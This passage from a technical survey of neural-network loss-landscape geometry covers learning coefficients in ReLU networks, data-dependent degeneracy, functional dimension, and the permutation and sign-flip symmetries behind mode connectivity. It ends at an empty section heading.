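They interpret the theorem as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, because lower rank goes with lower λ. They connect rank to λ by using half the Jacobian's rank as the learning coefficient, which is valid when the quadratic approximation to the loss is exact. The approximation isn't exact at a unit whose weights are all zero. Half the rank is too low there, for the same reason as in the attention example, where half the rank was 3.5 and λ was 5. Graziani's bound supports the weaker conclusion that losing rank brings λ below the symmetry-corrected value.

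### What changes with ReLU

Liam Carroll's 2021 thesis classifies the weights that give the same function in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and one output. If the target comes from such a network with no spare units, and each of its units switches on along a different line in the input plane, then every surplus unit in a larger network is either inactive or shares a line with one of the target's units. The slopes of the units that share a line add up to the required slope. Up to this point, the classification matches the one for tanh networks.

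Different weights can also give the same ReLU network function without any spare units. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), reversing the sign of a unit's input changes the function by a linear term, and the terms from several units can cancel. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) for every x, but rescaling and reordering units cannot turn one side into the other. These reversals give extra copies of the minimum only for special functions, and the copies are discrete, so the reversal itself creates no flat direction.

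Duplicate ReLU units also have a different exponent. Suppose two units with one input and with biases represent a single ReLU. If their switching points move a distance δ apart while the function stays the same outside the gap, the function changes by at most about δ over an interval of length δ, so the loss grows like |δ|³. The separation therefore adds 1/3 to λ, instead of the 1/4 that a fourth-order term would add. The total slope and the average switching point each add 1/2, so λ is 4/3.

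Aoyagi gives a formula for the learning coefficient λ of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. To apply it, one removes the units that stay off, divides the others into groups and adds up the groups' reduced-rank coefficients. If the two copies form one group, the formula gives λ = 1. Its derivation compares polynomials on each region of inputs where the same units are on, with constants that depend on the size of the region. The comparison fails here because the region between the switching points shrinks to nothing as the copies merge. The formula is more reliable if the boundaries between regions stay apart.

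A ReLU network with more than one hidden layer can lose rank without any inactive or redundant unit. The network f(x) = a ReLU(c ReLU(bx)) gives zero for every input whenever c is negative, because the inner ReLU never outputs a negative number. As long as c stays negative, all three weights can vary without changing the output, even if none of them is zero. Kohn and colleagues warn that an equivalence between lost rank and spare units might not hold for ReLU, and this example shows that it fails under their definitions. Weights with lower rank include half of weight space in this network, so random initial weights with a symmetric distribution land there half the time. In monomial networks with at least two inputs and a high enough power, such weights have zero volume.

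## Degeneracy that depends on the data

The data can cause degeneracy even when every unit is active. For example, if two pixels are equal in every training image, only the sum of a unit's weights on those pixels affects the training loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this degeneracy to linear dependence among the activations in a layer, linear dependence among the gradients passed back to that layer, and units that switch on for the same inputs.

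### Dependent activations and dependent gradients

The weight W_ij multiplies the activation f_j of unit j and adds the result to p_i, the total input of unit i in the next layer. The derivative of an output y with respect to this weight is therefore a product of two factors,

∂y/∂W_ij = (∂y/∂p_i) f_j.

The factor ∂y/∂p_i is the backpropagated gradient. At the original weights, each entry of the Hessian of the behavioral loss is, up to a constant, an average of products of such derivatives. A linear dependence in either factor across the data therefore gives the Hessian zero modes.

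Suppose that the activations in a layer satisfy Σⱼ cⱼfⱼ(x) = 0 for every x in the data. Then adding any multiple of the vector c to the incoming weights of a next-layer unit leaves that unit's input unchanged on the data. Each such linear dependence therefore gives one flat direction per next-layer unit, and the loss on the data stays exactly constant however far the weights move along these directions. The simplest example is a pixel that is black (zero) in every image, because the weights leaving it have no effect on the next layer's inputs.

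Suppose that the gradients satisfy Σᵢ cᵢ ∂y/∂pᵢ = 0 for every output and every x in the data. Changing the units' inputs in proportion to c then has no first-order effect on the outputs. The weights from any unit in the preceding layer can produce this change, so each dependence adds as many zero modes as that layer has units. But the gradients change with the weights, so these zero modes need not be flat. For example, separating duplicate tanh units raises the loss at fourth order.

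Both effects appear in the model f(x) = (wx + b)² at w = 1 and b = −1 when the only input is x = 1. The gradient 2(wx + b) is zero there, so both weights are zero modes. Changing w by s and b by t gives a behavioral loss of (s + t)⁴, so only the direction (1, −1) is flat. That direction exists because x equals the constant 1 that multiplies the bias. The learning coefficient λ is 1/4. Adding the input x = 2 raises λ to 3/4, and adding x = 3 as well raises it to 1, the regular value for two weights.

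### Units that switch on together

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive. If s units in one layer are on for exactly the same data, they act as a linear layer that switches on and off. Multiplying their incoming weights by an invertible s × s matrix C and their outgoing weights by C⁻¹ then leaves every output on the data unchanged, provided that the units stay on for the same data as before. This condition holds if C has no negative entries. If the data are finite and none of these units has an input of exactly zero, it also holds for every C close enough to the identity.

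A set of s synchronised units therefore has s² free directions, compared with s from rescaling each unit. When s = 1, the only free direction is rescaling. A layer of four units has 4 free directions if all the units switch on for different data, 8 if they form two synchronised pairs, and 16 if all four are synchronised, the same number as in a layer without an activation.

Two attention heads of width k can also be synchronised, with the same attention pattern on all the data. Their value and output matrices can then mix. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this adds 2k² free directions if the value matrices have full rank. For k = 64, that is 8,192 directions, in addition to the 4,096 from each head's value–output symmetry.

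### A layer with twenty weights

These counts overlap, and a small network shows by how much. It has three inputs, four ReLU units, two outputs and no biases, so it has 20 weights. At the chosen weights, the hidden units compute

u₁ = ReLU(x₁), u₂ = ReLU(x₂), u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), u₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the outputs are u₁ + u₃ + u₄ and u₂ + u₃ − u₄. In the data, x₃ always equals x₁ + x₂, and x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign but otherwise vary freely. Units 1, 2 and 3 are therefore synchronised.

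| Source of freedom | Counted alone | After removing overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = x₁ + x₂, with four units in the next layer | 4 | 4 |
| u₃ = u₁ + u₂, with two outputs | 2 | 2 |
| Dependent gradients of units 1 to 3, with three inputs | 3 | 2 |
| Units 1 to 3 synchronised, unit 4 alone | 3² + 1² = 10 | 2² + 1² = 5 |
| Total | 19 | 13 |

One of the three gradient directions changes the weights in proportion to (1, 1, −1), a change that the dependence among the inputs already allows. For synchronised units, Bushnaq and colleagues avoid double counting by replacing the number of units with the dimension of the space their inputs span. That dimension is two for units 1 to 3, because on the data these units depend only on x₁ and x₂.

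A direct count gives the same total. On the data, units 1 to 3 together multiply (x₁, x₂) by a 2 × 2 matrix, which has four free parameters. Unit 4 contributes a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one, which has three. The outputs therefore depend on seven numbers, which leaves 20 − 7 = 13 free directions. Rescaling accounts for only 4 of these, so the symmetry-corrected count is 16, more than twice the seven that affect the outputs on these data.

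### Approximate freedom and the loss tolerance

Activations in a trained network are almost never exactly dependent. Suppose x₃ differs from x₁ + x₂ by noise of size 0.01. Moving a unit's incoming weights by s(1, 1, −1) then raises the behavioral loss by roughly 10⁻⁴s². Each weight can still move by about 1 at a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴, but by only about 0.01 at ε = 10⁻⁸. In the limit ε → 0, all four directions count as ordinary quadratic directions and together add 2 to λ, however small the noise is.

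Bushnaq and colleagues therefore stop short of the limit and define the learning coefficient at a loss scale ε as the slope of log V against log ε at that scale:

λ(ε) = ε (d/dε) log V(ε).

They compute V from the behavioral loss and define the effective parameter count at that scale as 2λ(ε). For their example c²w² + w⁴, one can now find λ(ε) exactly. The loss is below ε when w² is below ½(√(c⁴ + 4ε) − c²), and V is twice the square root of that bound. Differentiating its logarithm gives

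λ(ε) = ¼ [1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴)].

This depends only on the ratio ε/c⁴, so the change from 1/4 to 1/2 comes around ε = c⁴, as before. For c = 0.1 the values are:

| ε | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.289 | 0.58 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.461 | 0.92 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.495 | 0.99 |

The change is gradual, and the effective count is not a whole number in between.

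This definition does not by itself discount every weak direction. For a quadratic loss η²w², λ(ε) is 1/2 at every tolerance, even if η is tiny. It falls to zero only if w is limited to a range |w| ≤ R and ε exceeds η²R², because then the whole range has loss below ε. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a direction in the activations stops counting once its typical size is below √ε, which implicitly takes R to be about 1. Unlike the limiting λ, the effective count at a finite scale depends on the size of the neighbourhood considered in weight space.

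The tolerance is also a choice. Bushnaq and colleagues say that how to set it is an open question, and suggest using the variation between models trained from different random starts. They conjecture that a representation with no redundancy would need 2λ(ε) parameters to capture the network's behaviour up to noise of size ε, and propose a change of coordinates, the interaction basis, as a step towards such a representation.

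The behavioral loss can have a lower learning coefficient than the training loss, contrary to one claim in their case for using it. They argue that this can't happen because matching every output is stricter than matching the average loss. That is true of exact matches, but λ also depends on how fast each loss rises away from its minimum. If f = w² and the target is −1, the training loss (w² + 1)² rises by about 2w² near its minimum at w = 0, so its λ is 1/2. The behavioral loss is w⁴, so its λ is 1/4. When the network fits its targets exactly, the squared-error loss and the behavioral loss are the same.

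*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a related count to image classifiers. Its "behavioral recovery rank" is the number of eigenvectors of the behavioral Hessian needed to reproduce a trained network's outputs within a tolerance τ. The paper compares this rank with the number of individual weights that pruning must keep to meet the same tolerance. A direction that combines many weights adds only one to the recovery rank, but pruning may have to keep many weights to preserve it.

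### Functional dimension on a batch of inputs

Grigsby and colleagues had already defined a version of this count for ReLU networks that needs no tolerance. They collect the outputs for a finite batch of inputs into one vector and take the rank of its matrix of first derivatives with respect to the weights. This rank, called the batch functional dimension, is at most the number of outputs times the batch size. Its largest value over all finite batches is the functional dimension. The rank of the behavioral Hessian on a batch equals the batch functional dimension.

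The rank depends on which inputs switch each unit on. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, work through the four-weight network f(x) = b·ReLU(ax + c) + d on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. For typical weights, the rank is 1 if the unit is off for all three inputs, because only d affects the outputs. It is 2 if the unit is on for one input and 3 if it is on for two. If the unit is on for all three, the rank is 2 again, because the outputs then lie on a straight line, which is determined by its slope and height.

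They prove that the rank is constant in a neighbourhood of every weight setting outside a set of zero volume. Near such a setting, the weights that give the same outputs on the batch form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the rank. By the volume argument for smooth surfaces of minima, the learning coefficient of the behavioral loss there is half the batch functional dimension. For the twenty-weight network, the coefficient is 7/2.

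Bona-Pellissier and colleagues then measured these ranks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width on 6,000 images and compared the ranks on those images, on 20,000 test images and on random Gaussian inputs. At width 30 the network has 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden units, so rescaling alone limits the rank to 25,630. (This limit applies to the logits. The softmax would remove another 31 directions.)

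On Gaussian inputs, the rank began at this maximum and had fallen to 24,769 after 3,000 passes through the training data. The rank on the training images fell throughout training, even long after pass 120, by which point the network classified all of them correctly. The rank on the test images also fell, but more slowly. Across networks trained at widths from 1 to 85, the rank on Gaussian inputs was nearly always the maximum. The ranks on the training and test images were lower and grew more and more slowly with width.

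Some of the gap between digits and Gaussian inputs is unrelated to training. Dozens of border pixels in MNIST are black in every training image, so in a network of width 30, the 30 weights attached to each of these pixels have no effect on the outputs for those images. This may partly explain why the rank on the training images rose towards its maximum when Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added strong noise to the pixels, including those at the border. The batch size also limits the rank at the largest widths, because the 6,000 training images provide 60,000 output values, which is below the maximum rank from width 65 upwards. Neither effect explains why the rank fell during training at width 30, since the images and the architecture stayed the same.

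Bona-Pellissier and colleagues propose a geometric reason for that fall. Weight regions of low rank tend to produce outputs at the edge of the set that the network can reach. If the targets lie outside the set, as exact labels do for a softmax, the closest reachable outputs are often at the edge. They illustrate this with a schematic but do not prove it for trained networks. Giving some training images random labels, which makes the function harder to fit, clearly raised the rank on the training images at widths 50 and 60. At width 30, the rank rose for the first 500 random labels and then levelled off.

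### Freedom that exists for every input but not for all weights

A low rank on the data does not prove that the data are the cause, because ReLU networks can lose rank for every input. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetry" for any redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling. These are not generic symmetries, because they exist only at some weights. They describe four ways in which one can arise:

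- A unit is off for every input and stays off when its weights change slightly.
- Two units in consecutive layers are never on together, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later ReLU cuts off everything that some earlier weights influence.
- The activations that reach a unit while it is on all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

Each kind of degeneracy also has a weaker form that depends on the data. For instance, two units that are never on together in the training images may be on together for another image.

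To find out how common the stronger form is, the three researchers drew 5,000 random initializations for each of several architectures. In the main experiment, the input and all hidden layers had the same width, and each network had one output. The table gives the percentage of draws that reached the maximum functional dimension.

| Weight layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
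| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The true percentages may be higher, because a finite sample of inputs can only underestimate the functional dimension. The researchers used 100 times as many inputs as the maximum dimension and report that their conclusions do not depend on the number of inputs.

Where many draws reached the maximum functional dimension, the other values clustered at intervals of about the width. The researchers argue that units that are always off cannot explain this, because each reduces the functional dimension by twice the width. That reduction is correct for most layers, but a unit in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight here, so switching it off removes the width plus one, which would produce roughly the observed spacing.

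Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, some open region of weight space has no redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling hidden units. The maximum functional dimension is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, which earlier work had established only for certain sequences of widths. Any further loss of rank must come from the particular weights or from the inputs.

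They also construct an open set of weights for which no smaller version of the architecture can compute the same function, yet the weights can still vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. Removing dead and duplicate units would not eliminate this redundancy.

### Tests for the cause of a free direction

Changing the data is the most direct test. In the twenty-weight network, the rank rises as the inputs vary more widely, even though the weights stay the same:

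| Inputs | Rank | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = x₁ + x₂, with x₁ and x₂ of the same sign | 7 | 13 |
| x₃ = x₁ + x₂, with any x₁ and x₂ | 12 | 8 |
| Any x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 16 | 4 |

Nine of the thirteen free directions therefore depended on the data, and the other four were rescalings. Adding inputs cannot lower the rank, because each input adds rows to the matrix of derivatives.

One can also apply the test after restricting the data. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that the learning coefficient measures degeneracy over the whole data distribution, while the "data-refined" version from Wang and co-authors (2024) measures it over a chosen subset. The paper's own method looks for directions in weight space that a network does not need on some inputs, and it does not require choosing the subsets in advance.

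Changing the weights distinguishes generic symmetries from flat directions that exist only at particular weight settings. If unit 4's outgoing weights are zero, the rank is 14 even when the inputs vary freely, because that unit's three incoming weights have no effect. Changing the outgoing weights slightly restores the rank to 16. For ReLU networks, a small change may not be enough, since a unit can stay off throughout an open region of weight space. It is then necessary to try many distant weight settings and take the highest rank. With six weight layers of width 5, only about one random draw in a hundred reaches that rank.

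We must still check that a free direction is free for every input. For a generic symmetry, this follows from algebra, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c and every z. For other free directions, one usually has to sample. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that if n random inputs are sampled, with n at least 2r/p, the chance of missing the full rank is at most 4/(np). Here r is the highest rank that any inputs can give, and p is the probability that a random input falls in the least likely region on which the function is linear.

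The twenty-weight network has eight such regions. They are equally likely for standard Gaussian inputs, so p = 1/8 and r = 16. The chance of a miss is at most 1/8 with 256 inputs and at most 1/80 with 2,560. In a large network, some regions can be so unlikely that no feasible sample reaches them. On Gaussian inputs, the trained MNIST network of width 30 fell 861 short of its maximum rank. Some of that shortfall may be freedom that exists for every input, and some may disappear if the sample of 20,000 included more inputs.

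## Permutations and sign flips: equivalent copies of a minimum

The free directions counted so far are all continuous, so the weights can move along them by any small amount. Networks also have finite symmetries, which take a weight setting to a separate one that computes the same function. These symmetries produce enormous numbers of equivalent minima but do not change the learning coefficient λ.

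### The number of copies

The next layer adds up the contributions of the hidden units, so their order does not matter. Swapping two units together with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged if both use the same activation. A layer of h units therefore has h! equivalent orders.

If the activation is odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Tanh is odd, so a layer of h tanh units has 2^h sign choices and, counting permutations, 2^h h! equivalent settings. For ten units this is about 3.7 billion. The logistic function is not odd, but it satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the same flip works if the next layer's biases absorb the constant.

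With several hidden layers, the counts for each layer are multiplied together. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) puts the number of reorderings for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, at around 10^6000.

*On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) describes the geometry of these copies for tanh networks. All copies of a minimum lie on one sphere, because reordering weights and changing their signs preserves the sum of their squares. For a hidden layer with h units, these transformations form the same group as the symmetries of an h-dimensional cube. A search for the best weights can therefore be limited to a wedge that contains one copy of each setting, for example by requiring the units' biases to be positive and in descending order. With ten units in one hidden layer, the wedge occupies one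 part in 3.7 billion of the weight space.

### When the function determines the weights

Hecht-Nielsen asked in 1990 whether tanh networks have any symmetries besides permutations and sign flips. Sussmann's theorem rules them out for networks with one hidden layer and no inactive or duplicate units (counting sign-flipped copies as duplicates). *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) calls weights with inactive or duplicate units reducible and all others irreducible. Sussmann also proved that weights are reducible exactly when a network with fewer hidden units can compute the same function.

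Chen and colleagues proved that every analytic transformation of the whole weight space that preserves the function of a multilayer tanh network is a combination of exchanges and sign flips. Their theorem assumes that the transformation is analytic, rather than that the weights are irreducible. For one hidden layer, this follows from Sussmann's result. At irreducible weights, the transformation must agree with one of the 2^h h! combinations of exchanges and sign flips. By continuity, it agrees with the same combination throughout some small region, and two analytic maps that agree on a region agree everywhere. The theorem would fail without analyticity, because a function-preserving transformation could then move reducible weights and leave all others in place.

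For deeper networks, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) proves that the function determines the weights up to the same symmetries under stricter conditions. For example, the biases in a layer must be nonzero and differ in absolute value, and certain ratios of weights must not equal fractions with small denominators. Typical weights satisfy these conditions, but Fefferman and Markel did not claim that the conditions are necessary. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) studies the same question for other S-shaped activations.

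### Why finite symmetries leave λ unchanged

Suppose a finite group with M transformations preserves the loss, and take a region of weight space that the group maps to itself. The wedge and its M images fill this region and overlap only on their boundaries, which have zero volume. Exchanges and sign flips preserve volume, so each image contains the same volume of low-loss weights, and

V(ε) = M · V_wedge(ε).

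Multiplying V by a constant changes neither λ nor the multiplicity m. Separate copies of a minimum don't affect its local learning coefficient either, because a small enough ball around the minimum contains none of them. Varadarajan and colleagues make the constant-factor argument for the symmetries of an input graph, but it holds for any finite group that preserves the loss and volume.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* attributes both the connected valleys of the loss and the dense cluster of zero Hessian eigenvalues to rescaling and permutation symmetries together. But only rescaling creates flat directions by itself. A permutation can have an indirect effect at the weights it leaves fixed.

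The network f(x) = tanh(ux) + tanh(vx) has outgoing weights fixed at 1, so its only symmetry is exchanging u and v. Where u = v, increasing u and decreasing v by the same small amount must have the same effect as the reverse change, so the first-order effect on the function is zero. If the target is 2 tanh(x), the minimum is at u = v = 1. The excess loss near this minimum behaves like s² + d⁴, where s = u + v − 2 and d = (u − v)/2. The d direction is a zero mode but not a flat direction, and λ is 3/4. If the target has two different slopes, λ is 1.

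Removing the duplicate copies does not undo this drop. In the half-plane u ≥ v, taking p = d² as a coordinate turns the loss into s² + p², which looks regular, but makes the area element proportional to p^(−1/2), which is infinite at p = 0. The p direction therefore contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, and the total is still 3/4.

### The effect on the free energy

If a minimum has M separate copies and the prior treats them equally, the marginal likelihood is M times the contribution of one copy. The free energy is therefore log M lower than a calculation around a single copy would give. For 100 hidden units, log 100! is about 364, and the sign flips of tanh add 100 log 2, or about 69. Unlike the complexity term λ log n, these numbers don't grow with the number of examples n. For the 784–100–10 ReLU classifier, λ log n would be about 436,000 at n = 60,000 if λ were at its upper bound. In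 a network with the shape of GPT-2 small, reordering feed-forward units and attention heads gives a log M of about 259,000, which is 0.4% of the upper bound on λ before multiplying that bound by log n.

Restricting the prior to the wedge and renormalising it raises its density there by a factor of M, so the free energy equals that of the whole space. The constant log M is therefore not an advantage of having more copies. Within one network, it also cancels in a comparison of two solutions with the same number of copies.

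The effect of the number of copies on the free energy does not cancel between two solutions if one of them has duplicate units. When k of the h units are identical, reordering them changes nothing, so the solution has h!/k! distinct copies. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* gives (h − k)! instead, but that formula gives one copy for three units of which two are identical, and these have three distinct orders. With ten identical units, the loss of copies raises the free energy by log 10!, about 15.1, relative to a solution whose units all differ. This equals the effect of raising λ by 2.2 at n = 1,000, or by 1.1 at n = 1,000,000.

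The lower λ of duplicate units usually outweighs this. For tanh units with one input and no biases, Kurumadani's bounds imply that nine surplus copies add at most 1.5 to λ, whereas nine units that all serve a purpose add 9. The difference is at least 7.5 log n, which is about 52 at n = 1,000. The constant C in the volume law also differs between solutions, so log M alone is not enough to decide a close comparison.

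Counting copies as separate also requires that their low-loss regions do not overlap. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) proves that as a layer with a fixed number of inputs and outputs gets wider, the distance from a minimum to its nearest equivalent copy shrinks relative to the length of the weight vector. In the two-slope example, if the target slopes are 1 + δ and 1 − δ, the loss midway between the two minima is of order δ⁴. The two regions merge at tolerances well above that, where the exponent looks like 3/4, and separate at tolerances well below it, where the exponent is 1. For δ = 0.1, it takes more than 10,000 examples to tell the copies apart.

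### Saddles where two copies meet

The weights at which two units are identical form a subspace, and exchanging the units leaves every point in it unchanged. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps never leaves this subspace if it starts there, and never enters it in finite time if it starts outside. This is because the gradient at a point in the subspace must also be unchanged by the exchange, so it has no component that separates the units. A minimum of the loss within the subspace is therefore a critical point of the full loss, though it may be a saddle.

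Their example is a loss that increases with (w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)². Its minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1). On the line w₁ = w₂, the lowest point is where both weights equal the cube root of 3, about 1.44. Moving the weights apart by equal amounts lowers the product towards 2 without changing the sum, so the loss falls and the point is a saddle between the two minima.

*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) constructs paths of this kind in neural networks. The method gradually reduces the distance between two units' incoming weights, minimising the loss over everything else at each step. Once the incoming weights match, the outgoing weights can be made equal without changing the loss, the units exchanged, and the path retraced. After one pair has merged, every other reordering of the layer can also be reached at the same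 loss. One unit's outgoing weights can be added to the other's and set to zero, so that its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of a third unit. The third unit's outgoing weights can then be transferred to it in the same way, which allows the third unit's incoming weights to change in turn.

Brea and colleagues also state that the gradient is zero however one divides the outgoing weights between the merged units, which would give a plane of critical points with one dimension per next-layer unit. This is correct if the next layer has one unit. If it has more, the loss is still constant on the plane, but the gradient with respect to a copy's incoming weights depends on that copy's outgoing weights, and is certain to be zero only when these are a multiple of the original unit's outgoing weights. The theorem in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks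 to overparameterization* (2019) covers only these multiples, which give one dimension of critical points for each added unit.

The difference helps explain why duplicate units rarely form poor local minima in larger networks. On the rest of the plane the loss is the same but the gradient is generally nonzero, so some nearby weights have a lower loss. With a single output, the earlier criterion applies, and some critical points can be local minima.

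In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often training ends at such points. They trained small single-output networks without biases on a regression problem with two inputs. Between 10% and 30% of the runs converged to a solution with duplicate units and the same loss as a narrower network. When they added biases, almost all of these local minima disappeared.

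*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves that every division gives a local minimum if the narrower network is at a local minimum and slight changes to the incoming weights of the unit being split do not change its outputs on the training data. A ReLU unit that stays off for all the training data is an example of such a unit.

Martinelli and colleagues also found channels that run alongside the lines of saddles. In a channel, two units' incoming weights approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions, and the loss keeps falling very slowly. The pair does not become redundant. The difference between two nearly equal units, multiplied by a large number, approximates a derivative, so in the limit the pair computes

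cσ(w·x) + (v·x)σ′(w·x),

which one ordinary unit cannot. Nearly equal incoming weights are therefore not enough to identify duplicate units.

### How extra width connects the copies

Suppose a network with one hidden layer needs at least r hidden units to fit the target exactly, and its solution at that width is unique up to reordering the units. At width r, it has r! isolated minima. Şimşek and colleagues prove that adding one unit joins them all into a connected set with zero loss. If the extra unit has zero outgoing weights, its incoming weights can move until they match those of another unit. The outgoing weights can then shift from the original unit to the extra one, which makes the original unit the new spare. Repeating these steps can put the units in any order. In a deeper network, one extra unit in each hidden layer is enough.

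For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts shows that the same holds at all reducible weights, with sign flips included. If at least half of the units are spare, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two weight settings that compute the same function.

The connected set consists of flat pieces, which Şimşek and colleagues count exactly. To build one at width m, assign each unit either to one of the r required roles, with every role filled, or to a group of surplus units. Units in the same role share incoming weights, and their outgoing weights add up to the required value. Surplus units in the same group also share incoming weights, but their outgoing weights add up to zero. The number of ways to fill r roles with m units is

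G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) (r choose i) iᵐ,

where i runs from 1 to r. The number of zero-loss pieces, T(r, m), is the sum over u from 0 to m − r of

(m choose u) · B(u) · G(r, m − u),

where u is the number of surplus units and B(u) is the number of ways to divide them into groups.

Extra width also multiplies the critical points of networks that are too narrow to fit the target. Each critical point of a network with r − 1 units, none of them redundant, becomes G(r − 1, m) separate families at width m. For a target that needs four units, the counts are:

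| Width m | Zero-loss pieces | Families from each width-3 critical point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 36 |
| 5 | 360 | 150 |
| 10 | 20,479,560 | 55,980 |

When r is large and the network has only h extra units, there are about r/(2(h + 1)) times as many non-optimal families as zero-loss pieces. When m is much larger than r, the zero-loss pieces outnumber the non-optimal families, even after including the critical points of all narrower networks, provided those networks do not have too many distinct critical points.

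Şimşek and colleagues connect these counts to training. In their experiments with a four-unit target, networks of width 5 reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starts, while networks of width 45 did so consistently. The counts fit this trend but do not fully explain it, because the number of zero-loss pieces does not determine how many starting points lead to them. At width 5, these pieces already outnumber the families from any one width-3 critical point by more than two to one, yet some starts still failed to reach zero loss.

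The zero-loss set can also have parts outside these pieces. Şimşek and colleagues rule this out for inputs that cover the whole space and activations with infinitely many nonzero derivatives of both even and odd order at zero. Softplus and the logistic function do not satisfy this condition on derivatives and have additional invariances. Şimşek and colleagues also trained 50 networks of width 10 on a four-unit target, using an activation that satisfies the condition, and all of them reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden units was either a copy of a target unit or surplus. Among the surplus units, 34 had no outgoing weight and 54 belonged to pairs whose units cancelled each other.

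## Whether permutations explain the loss barriers between trained networks

Each minimum has many permuted copies, and independent training runs have no reason to end at the same one. Two runs could therefore learn much the same hidden units but store them in a different order. Averaging their weights would then mix unrelated units and give a poor network. In practice, averaging independently trained networks usually does give a poor network. If the order of the units is the only reason, reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging should make the averaged network perform well.

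### Barriers on the straight line

For two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂, the loss barrier is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max { L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] },

where α runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds the interpolated loss of the endpoints. It cannot be negative, because the difference is zero at both ends, but papers that measure only the midpoint sometimes report small negative values. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two known ways to obtain such pairs. One can train a single network for a while and then continue with two separate copies, or permute the units of a network that was independent from the start.

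The loss (w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)² has minima at (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the barrier between them comes entirely from a permutation. On the line between the minima, the sum of the weights stays at 3, and the loss a fraction α of the way along is α²(1 − α)², which peaks at 1/16. Swapping the two weights at one end makes the endpoints identical, so the barrier disappears.

Continuous symmetries create barriers too. For the loss (ab − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie on one curve of zero loss, but the loss at their midpoint is about 4.1. This network has only one hidden unit, so no permutation can remove the barrier. A barrier on the straight line between two minima therefore doesn't prove that they are disconnected. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes curved low-loss paths between trained networks, and cites a proof by Nguyen that all the global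 minima form one connected set in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activations.

Sometimes even a curved path can't join two minima without a permutation. The hyperbola ab = 1 has two branches, and no path of zero loss joins them. Linear networks with larger invertible matrices also have disconnected minima, because the determinant of a matrix can't change sign continuously while the matrix stays invertible. Swapping two units reverses that sign. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to prove that, once the hidden layers have at least two units, a curve of zero loss connects any two minima after a suitable permutation.

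### The conjecture of Entezari and co-authors

In 2021, Rahim Entezari and co-authors conjectured that permutations account for the barriers between the solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds in sufficiently wide networks. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) state this formally in *REPAIR*: there is a set S that contains an SGD solution with high probability, and a rule Q that assigns a permutation to each solution in S, such that for any θ₁ and θ₂ in S, the barrier between them is close to zero after Q(θ₁) reorders the units of θ₁.

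Here the permutation depends on θ₁ but not on θ₂. As a result, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out, low-loss paths made of straight segments must already connect the solutions before any permutation. Let θ₁′ be the permuted copy of θ₁. The barrier between θ₁′ and every solution in S is near zero, and S includes θ₁, so the path from θ₁ to θ₁′ to θ₂ has low loss throughout.

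Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, informally state the conjecture that each solution can be permuted once so that every pair is connected. Experiments usually test only whether each pair of networks has some permutation that connects it. Passing this weaker test does not establish the conjecture, since networks B and C can each align with A and still have a barrier between them.

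### How to find a permutation

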